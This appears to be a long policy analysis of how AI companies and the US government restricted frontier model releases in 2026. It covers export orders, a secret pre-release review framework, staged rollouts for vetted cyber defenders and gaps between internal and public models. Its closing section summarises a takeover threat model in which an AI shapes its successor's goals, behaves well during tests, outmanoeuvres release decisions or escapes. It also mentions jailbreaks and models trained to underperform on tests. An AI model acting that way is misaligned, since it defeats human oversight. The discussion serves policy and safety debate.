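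The government's legal power to do this is doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. Fable 5's users receive its answers but not its weights. The government could argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to export. Harvard Law Review's essay finds this unconvincing, because giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

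One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23. The government withdrew the order a week later, which made the suit largely moot. Kessler told Congress in July that letters of this kind did not need approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments. He added that AI companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process that Trump created by executive order on June 2.

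## GPT-5.6 and the United States review of models before release

The voluntary testing process that Kessler mentioned comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5. Three weeks later, while officials were still working out the details, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI did so for 13 days.

Such a review could remove the penalty for waiting if it delayed every leading company about equally. That depends on what the review requires and whom it leaves out.

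### What the order sets up

The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to design a process with four steps:

1. Tests. Agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. Designation. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how good a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies.
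3. Government access. A developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections against leaks and theft of trade secrets.
4. Trusted partners. The developer and the government together choose organisations that will get the model early, mainly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Every step of the review is voluntary for the developer. The executive order allows 30 days for government review, down from 90 in an unsigned draft, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order sets no standard a model must meet before release and doesn't specify what happens if officials dislike what they find. It also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a biological virus.

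Another part of the order addresses two weaknesses of Project Glasswing, which found flaws much faster than volunteers could fix them and left out most small organisations. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. Other officials were to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the next financial year.

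### What the 30 days come before

Press accounts differ on which release the 30 days come before. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), for example, puts them before release to the public. The order puts them before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, reads the order the same way and points out that it never defines "other trusted partners".

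Under the order, the government gets the model first, then the partners, then the public. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does. A company that gave the government the full 30 days and then its partners two weeks would release the model to the public after 44 days. The order does not address releases that skip the partners and go straight to general availability. Presumably the 30 days would then come before the public launch, which may be where the confusion started.

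Leicht had forecast this sequence in May. It supports his forecast better than Mythos Preview did, although officials had already argued over the order for weeks before Trump signed it.

A company also could not rely on the order to sue if a review exceeded the 30-day limit, because under section 5 the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

Section 3(c), the promise the administration quotes most often, provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence or preclearance for AI models. A White House official later told Axios that the order bars such requirements, which goes further than the text. The clause stops officials from claiming a licensing power under section 3 but leaves their powers under other laws intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict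 Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restrictions did not violate the clause, but they were hard to reconcile with its spirit.

### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

On June 24, Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group of partners first because the government had requested it, The Information reported. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traces the request to the White House offices that handle cybersecurity and science policy. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

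Altman also wrote to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which does not necessarily mean that officials approved each one. The memo is probably more accurate, because Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own employees, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026) also reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the number of partners at 20.

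The preview began on June 26 with three models. Sol was the largest, followed by Terra and Luna. On ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as many tokens. OpenAI judged Sol to be still below its Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack by itself.

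OpenAI gave its own reasons for releasing the model in phases: tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, Sol was a large step up from earlier models, and the preview would show whether the new filters blocked legitimate work. These reasons are sensible, but OpenAI apparently would not have acted on them alone. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. Twenty organisations are also a small sample for learning how the filters will affect millions of ordinary users.

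OpenAI objected to the procedure in the same announcement. It wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and foreign partners. It agreed to the process this time because it thought doing so was the surest way to a wide release within weeks.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that OpenAI had the government's "green light". The White House disputed this. An official said in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI made the model generally available on July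 9. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus plan and above got Sol, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026).

It is unclear how the model itself changed during those 13 days. Altman later mentioned "many changes", but OpenAI had started discussions with officials before June 12 and may have made many of those changes before the preview began. By the end of the 13 days, CAISI had done more testing and the public could use the model.

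Anthropic took 63 days to get from announcing Mythos Preview to selling a model of that class to the public, and OpenAI took 13. If security alone determined how long companies restrict a model, those periods should be similar for models with similar hacking abilities. OpenAI's preparation may explain some of the difference. Before the preview, it spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards, including more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) of automated attacks. Defenders had also worked with Mythos Preview for almost three months by then, so another model of similar strength added less risk.

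The delay probably did OpenAI little competitive harm. Fable 5, its main competitor's best public model, was also off the market for the first five days of the preview. Fable 5 returned on July 1, leaving only eight days when it was on sale and GPT-5.6 was still held back. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported the day before the launch that reviewers were already praising GPT-5.6.

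### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with selected companies the next day. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those with access to its details. Companies had been able to suggest edits to a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text at the meeting, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so even the companies that saw the rules have to rely partly on memory.

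Most of what the public knows therefore comes from anonymous sources. Those quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describe a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Various officials, rather than a single agency, carry out the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have only limited access.

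Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the review would also restrict internal deployment, which many proposals for AI rules overlook. The leaked description does not make clear whose employees it covers.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. This makes the tests more realistic, because reviewers see the same safeguards that customers will. But a company that learns of a serious fault in the fourth week has to postpone its launch or release the model with the fault. An earlier check would leave more time for repairs, but the model might change a great deal afterwards.

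Outsiders have little chance of checking how well the framework works. It has no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release, even though unreleased OpenAI models had recently been involved in the Hugging Face breach. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while the government implemented the order. Keeping the hacking tests secret may be justified, since a company could train its model to do badly on them, but the reason for keeping the deadlines, the definitions or the way officials choose partners secret is less clear. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that US allies outside the process also have to guess how it will work.

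The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

The administration has been more open about a separate agreement on safety inside the companies. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", whose four points centre on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for it (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end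 of the month. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The agreement is not binding and does not replace the review of models before release.

### Why open models are exempt

Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). According to Axios, the framework explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. At the August meeting, officials told companies that they were considering extending the review to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*).

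The exemption is backwards from a security standpoint. Testing before release is more important for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall open weights. The exemption also covers the Chinese models that most worry US officials.

There are practical arguments for exempting open models from review, however. A voluntary American process gives officials little influence over a Chinese company, and reviewing only American open models would slow them down but not their Chinese competitors. Open models have also been less capable than the best closed ones, so defenders usually have some warning of what an open model will be able to do. That argument gets weaker as the lag shrinks. It would fail if a developer published the weights of the world's most capable model, which the framework as described would allow without any review.

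Companies that make open models aren't sure whether the exemption helps them. It spares them paperwork, but some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Some were also unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily, or what that would mean in practice.

### Licensing without rules

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the United States now effectively licenses frontier models. He says the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, and that companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objects on free-market grounds, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules.

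The timing partly supports Conner. OpenAI agreed to a restricted release two weeks after a government order forced Fable 5 off the market, and it must have known about that order. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. OpenAI also stood to benefit from good relations with the officials writing the framework.

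Even without threats, the order gives companies reasons to take part. hightechir points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the tests are secret, so a developer can only find out whether its model qualifies by talking to the government. The government also helps choose who gets early access, which makes taking part commercially valuable. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned in June that such arrangements "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

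The review resembles a licensing system, but without the usual published standard, deadline and way to appeal. Conner describes how officials might abuse it. For example, they could make one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election but not the other's, or delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that anything like them has happened. But outsiders could not easily detect such favouritism while the rules and the list of partners remain secret.

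Smaller companies have a more immediate complaint, which is that a secret review framework favors the big companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The big companies do have a limited advantage, because they helped edit the rules and know roughly what officials want. But they also bear the delays, while a company with a less advanced model can launch whenever it likes. A small company would be at a disadvantage later, when it built its first covered model and had to learn in a few weeks what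 its rivals had known for a year.

Others think the main fault is that companies can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways a voluntary process might miss a dangerous model: a major developer declines to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the danger. Representative Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under a civilian-led framework, because she thinks oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

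Those who hold this position and those who complain about licensing both want published rules, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release. Someone who thinks the government already does so in practice, as Conner does, has good reason to prefer a law that limits how it uses that power.

### Who pays for waiting

In the launch game, each firm gets 90 if both release early and 95 if both wait. A review that both firms accept therefore leaves both better off. But each firm would do better still by skipping the review while its rival waits, so a voluntary review needs some threat to deter firms from skipping it.

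The size of the necessary threat depends on how safe a firm is once it has complied. Suppose the government withdraws a model that skipped the review with probability *s*, and a model that went through it with probability *c*. A withdrawal costs 50, as before. If its rival complies, a firm expects 95 − 50*c* from complying and 120 − 50*s* from skipping, so it complies only if *s* − *c* is more than 0.5. With *s* at 0.7 and *c* at 0.1, complying is worth 90 and skipping 85. If *c* rises to 0.3, complying is worth only 80, and the firm skips the review even though the threat against skipping has not changed. (All these numbers are invented.)

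The withdrawal of Fable 5 makes *s* look higher to other companies, but it also makes *c* look higher, because Anthropic had tested that model with the government first. The framework's secrecy further weakens the incentive to comply, because a company that cannot read the standard cannot be confident that meeting it will protect its product. Publishing clear rules would therefore strengthen that incentive without harsher penalties.

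The waits also have to be similar. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days and GPT-5.6 waited 13, close enough that neither company gained much, but this was luck. Under the framework, one company's review might take 10 days and another's 30, and the company with the longer review would lose sales for reasons unrelated to the danger of its model.

Review delays only the companies that comply with it, which puts them at some disadvantage to those outside it. David Sacks made a broader version of this point in June when he warned about competition with China. The disadvantage is probably small if reviews stay short. If every American model waited 44 days, foreign customers would get each one about six weeks later than otherwise, but the delay would not grow from one generation to the next, because the time between releases would stay the same. Companies could also keep developing during the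 review, and a Chinese company that relies on distilling American models would have to wait for their release too.

Six weeks is still a large part of a four-to-seven-month lead, and that lead is an average that has already disappeared in some areas. According to Z.ai's own figures, its open model GLM-5.3 had already caught up with Sol at finding software flaws. A customer who mainly wants to find flaws could switch to such a model while the next American one is under review.

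## Gemini 4 Argon and other releases of autumn 2026

Google took part in the voluntary US review with Gemini 4 Argon, its first flagship model in nearly a year. It gave the model to a small group of security teams on September 30, 2026, and to paying customers on October 13. OpenAI had restricted GPT-6 Astra for less time that September, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November without any restricted period. But the restrictions on who may use these models for hacking have no end date.

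### Google's missing flagship

In May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company's next major model would arrive in June. Most people expected this to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, which never came out (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). In July Google was still testing 3.5 Pro with partners and promised to launch it "as soon as it's ready", but was already training Gemini 4, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026).

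Google kept releasing small, cheap models in its Flash series instead. Shao (2026) reports in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that by early September the best of them ranked only tenth on a closely watched index of model performance. Shao also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded versions of 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. Mills adds that poor morale at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, was partly to blame.

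None of these reasons involves safety. Google's longest delay of the year apparently came from trouble building a good enough model, though someone looking only at the dates might have mistaken it for caution.

### Thirteen days for Argon

Google launched the Fairwind Program for vetted defenders on September 2, before Argon was ready. The program started with another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and more than 650 partners around the world. Flynn (2026) wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" in which to secure their systems before attackers can use the new abilities. Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose software many others rely on.

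Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out fairly strict conditions for access. Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record, and partners may not share or resell access. Only an organisation's own security staff may use the model, and the organisation must track how they use it. Permitted work includes simulating attacks with permission and analysing malware, but only for defence or academic research.

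When Google announced Argon on September 30, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) said only that the model was "rolling out soon". *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that paid API customers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get access next, but that Google gave no date. According to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026), Google would widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough.

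According to Google's website, Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on October 13, when the company published Kavukcuoglu's second *Gemini 4 Argon* post (2026) under the page title "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone". Access was limited to paying users. Developers could use the model through the API, and subscribers to the AI Pro and Ultra plans could use it in the Gemini app (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026).

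Paying customers also got a more limited model than defenders did. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that Fairwind gives vetted defenders a version without the safeguards on hacking. Google added hundreds of partners to the programme on the same day.

### What set Google's dates

The government review may have affected when the first partners got Argon, but it probably doesn't explain why everyone else waited another 13 days. Under the executive order, officials get a model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners do. If Google followed that sequence, officials had already had their early access by September 30. The White House had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, but no official is known to have made a similar request of Google.

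Google's own explanation was that it needed to do more testing. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), covers hacking, manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It compares Argon with the critical capability levels in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which mark abilities that could lead to severe harm without precautions. Outside testers took part, and Google measured how well its safeguards resisted jailbreaks. Google concluded that Argon automated some parts of AI research but did not significantly speed up the research as a whole.

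The safety report is organised by type of risk rather than by date, so it is hard to tell what Google tested or changed after September 30. Much of this work probably started earlier, since 13 days is very little time for so many tests. The public version depended on the filters on hacking and the defenders' version did not, so Google may have used those days to check them, but this is only an inference from the difference between the two versions.

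Commercial timing explains the announcement better than it explains the wait before release. Schenck notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had both come out in the previous few days. By announcing Argon early, Google could advertise that it had beaten GPT-6 Astra on several tests before Argon was on sale. But a company behind its rivals has a strong reason to start selling as soon as it can.

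A shortage of chips is an unlikely reason for Google to have waited. The company said in July that its computing supply was constrained, but it then launched Argon at half price, and a company that could not serve its customers would probably not offer a discount to attract more. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) gives the introductory price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, doubling after November 30.

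Bloomberg reported on the day of the announcement that some Google employees had found Argon disappointing in internal tests, according to Mills. Google called the report inaccurate. If the report was right, Google may have used the limited release partly to improve the product. Agence France-Presse attributed the restriction to safety, judging by the headline of Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but the known facts are consistent with testing for either purpose.

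In any case, Google gave up fairly little by waiting. In the earlier invented example, where a model earns its best margins for 20 weeks, a 13-day wait would use up about 9% of that time. In the launch game, a firm whose rival has already released holds back only if a recall is fairly likely, and Google had reason to think one was after what happened to Fable 5.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

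GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, Axios reported at its launch on September 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks. OpenAI limited the model to businesses at first so they could deal with their vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

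They had only five days. By September 8, any business could use Astra through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A security team might fix a few urgent flaws in that time, but not much more.

Unexpectedly, the more dangerous Astra spent at most five days with selected partners, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated below Critical, spent 13. The main reason seems to be that more of Astra's delay came before its launch. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after concluding in early August that the model might be Critical, and a count that starts with the first outside users leaves out those weeks.

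The two kinds of delay have different effects, though. Extra testing before anyone outside the company has the model can improve its safeguards, and Astra did refuse far more jailbreaks than Sol. But it gives defenders no head start, because they can't use the model until it is released to them.

In late September, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol but said it was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to its best model, because of security issues, according to Mills. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the race argument, because Google was catching up. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so the cancellation hurt it less than the lack of a flagship had hurt Google.

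GPT-6.2 Astra was public by November, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second on its index of general ability, so the cancellation evidently did not leave OpenAI far behind. It is unclear whether OpenAI restricted the model before releasing it publicly, or for how long.

### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

On November 9 Anthropic released one model in two versions, as it had first done with Fable 5 in June. The public version, Fable 5.2, has strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes it as the company's most capable model for technical work. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the other version, Mythos 5.2.

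Both versions came out on the same day, so the restricted period was zero on the first of the five measures. Government testers may well have had access to the model earlier, under the promises Anthropic made when it brought Fable 5 back.

Anthropic could skip the restricted period partly because it had already done the vetting. It said its expanded Cyber Verification Program, which opened on October 6, covers Mythos 5.1 "and new models moving forward". A security team that qualified in October should therefore have been able to use Mythos 5.2 without being vetted again, and would have spent the previous weeks working with Mythos 5.1.

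### Shorter waits and lasting limits

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside access | September 30 | September 3 | November 9 |
| General availability | October 13 | By September 8 | November 9 (Fable only) |
| Restricted period | 13 days | At most 5 days | None |
| Access for vetted users | Fairwind Program | Daybreak Access, with the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers | Cyber Verification Program, and applications from biomedical organisations |
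| Held back from ordinary users | Risky help with hacking | The most advanced hacking abilities | Risky help with hacking and biology |
| Countries excluded from this model in particular | None known | None known | None known |

The companies' usual restrictions still apply, such as Anthropic's ban on users in China. Price also limits access, since Google and OpenAI excluded free-plan users at launch.

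All three companies released their new models to ordinary customers quickly but reserve the most dangerous uses for people they have vetted. In the spring, Anthropic had withheld the whole of Mythos Preview from the public. Paying customers waited at most two weeks for the three new models, whereas Leicht had predicted that ordinary consumers would wait a few months for each new model. His prediction is more accurate for hacking, where ordinary users are still waiting for abilities that selected defenders have had since the spring.

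Google forbids Fairwind partners to resell access, whereas Anthropic has arranged for security companies to build Mythos into their own products. A small firm that buys its security from a supplier may gain more from Anthropic's approach. But that approach also means more companies handle the model, and access could leak from any of them.

### Whether defenders can use two weeks

Defenders need more time than any of these restricted periods gave them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defences, "ideally in the next few months". Landolt and colleagues assumed that users take about nine weeks to install a repair. On that assumption, if one of Google's partners had found and fixed a flaw on September 30, the first day of restricted access, the repair would have reached its users around December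 2, 50 days after the public got Argon.

Google hopes to speed up the earlier steps with its repair tool, CodeMender, which Flynn claims can produce tested fixes in minutes instead of weeks. That would help most at a cloud company, which can install a fix on its own servers the same day. It would help much less with software that runs on other people's computers, and it would not give volunteer maintainers more time to read reports.

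Defenders can keep their head start after the public version goes on sale. As long as the filters work, attackers who use Argon, Astra or Fable get less help than the vetted teams do, and that advantage lasts until attackers can get an unfiltered model that is just as good. Open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, so the head start could last several months, even though ordinary customers waited only days for access.

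The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on the filters. If someone finds a jailbreak that unlocks most of a model's hacking abilities, all defenders lose their head start at once, including those who have only just passed the vetting. A company that has kept the whole model from the public avoids that risk, although it can still suffer a leak, as Anthropic did on the first day of Mythos Preview. A company with a public model has to notice the jailbreak and fix its filters before many attackers learn how to use it.

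Many of the organisations most at risk will never join a vetted programme because they have no security team. Help from people may be more useful to them than early access. Flynn reports that Google's charitable arm has spent $36 million on 35 clinics in the United States, which have given free, hands-on security help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and local utilities.

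## Models kept inside the company

The restricted periods compared so far all start when someone outside the company first gets a model. By then the company may have been using it for weeks or months. If this period of internal use grows longer, or the company makes faster progress during it, the public can fall further behind the company even if every new model becomes public within days of its launch.

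### Reasons to keep the best model

A strong model can help build the next one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, according to which its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. Research as a whole probably sped up by less, because experiments still take computing time however fast someone writes the code. But any gain is worth more to a developer if its rivals don't have it.

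Selling the model gives rivals the same help and lets them distil it. Keeping it internal prevents both, but not theft. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that a foreign government that wants to reach the frontier has to steal internal models, because the public ones are already months old. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

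A company short of chips also has to choose between serving customers and running its own experiments. Or it may think the model is too dangerous to sell. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, write that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic now believe this about their strongest internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

### What AI researchers expected

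For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 whether companies would release a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits, start-ups or large technology companies.

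Of the twenty interviewees who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company's culture or what governments did. The table shows how many interviews mentioned each reason.

| Reasons to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reasons to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
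| Rivals would get the same advantage | 12 | Investors and the need for revenue | 10 |
| Too little computing power for both uses | 10 | Governments might step in | 7 |
| Fear of copying or irresponsible use | 6 | Business model and a culture of openness | 6 |
| | | Customers know profitable uses that the developer doesn't | 4 |
| | | Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

A former employee of a frontier company estimated that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, few customers could outbid the company's own researchers for it. A start-up founder thought secrecy was less likely than people assume, because the companies have to raise "another $20 billion every year" and need growing sales to do it.

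The study is better evidence of the reasons than of the percentages. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, so those who took part may have been unusually interested in the subject, and they used Claude to sort the answers into the three groups. They also report that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such models for internal use. That is many more than ten, perhaps because the 17 include people who expected companies to sell weaker versions and keep the best.

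So far, the people who gave mixed answers look closest to being right. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone but routed requests for help building frontier AI to a weaker model, while its own researchers kept using the best one. This brings in revenue and protects the company's research lead.

### What outsiders can see of the gap

Public dates give a rough figure for the internal-public gap of four models.

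| Model | The company had it by | The public got it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of Claude | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | 10 to 12 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | June 9, 2026 (Fable 5, a successor) | 105 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 7, 2026 | By September 8, 2026 | At least 27 days |

The February date is the start of internal use, according to AI Futures Notes. The other starting points are either the end of training or the first sign that the model existed. The gap may not be shrinking as it appears to in the table, because the figure for Astra is only a minimum and a month now brings more progress than it did in 2022.

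A company can also have several unreleased models at once. In summer 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, but AI Frontiers reported that the mathematics model was separate and would stay unreleased for months. OpenAI's new flagship was therefore not its best model for mathematics. Field and colleagues describe the Olympiad model as a version of GPT-5, so even specialists can confuse a company's models.

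The best public data on the gap come from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's measurements of log-perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, these scores mean the models gave the right token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

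Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes an OpenAI chart that runs up to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used the same data but left out the internal model. They calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

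Because models now improve faster, the same release delay leaves the public further behind. Suppose a company's internal model scores 0.02 higher than its public one. That is a lead of 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. A company that takes seven weeks to release a model is therefore about seven times further ahead of the public in ability than it would have been with the same delay in 2024.

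Log-perplexity is a limited measure. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, so nobody can compare the scores with another company's. It also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and later stages add a lot of ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who wasn't sure log-perplexity was the right measure for controlling the pace of AI, but preferred it to measuring computing power. Much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently, which a count of chips would not reflect.

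Sometimes outsiders learn of an ability only because the company announces it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing, but that cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. Anthropic could have kept quiet, and outsiders would not have learned of the attack from its public models.

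### Why delaying only the release may backfire

In *Beware delaying public deployment*, AI Futures Notes argues that holding back releases can make the most serious dangers worse. The essay dates from about June 2026, when Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for four months. Its main worry is an AI that takes control of the world, either for goals that nobody gave it or on behalf of a few people. In simplified form, this could happen as follows:

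1. A company uses an AI for its own research, and the AI builds a more capable successor.
2. The company releases the successor to the public. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does.
3. Otherwise the company uses the successor for research, and the cycle starts again.

Testing each model before release might not prevent the disaster that follows, because by then the AI that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals. A successor able to take over could probably also behave well during tests or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. It would be extremely useful, so competition would push the company to release it. Someone might also steal it, or it might escape. AI Futures Notes concludes that the company should step in before it lets an AI do this kind of research.

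This reasoning explains why tests before release aren't enough, but a company could address that by testing a model before internal use and again before selling it, and still delay the release. The delay does harm because, while only the company and a few officials can use the newest AI, nobody else can see how fast it is improving, object to how the company uses it or prepare for what comes next. Outside safety researchers have to work with older models. The essay's author guesses that sharing a model with selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, loses most of the benefits of a public release.

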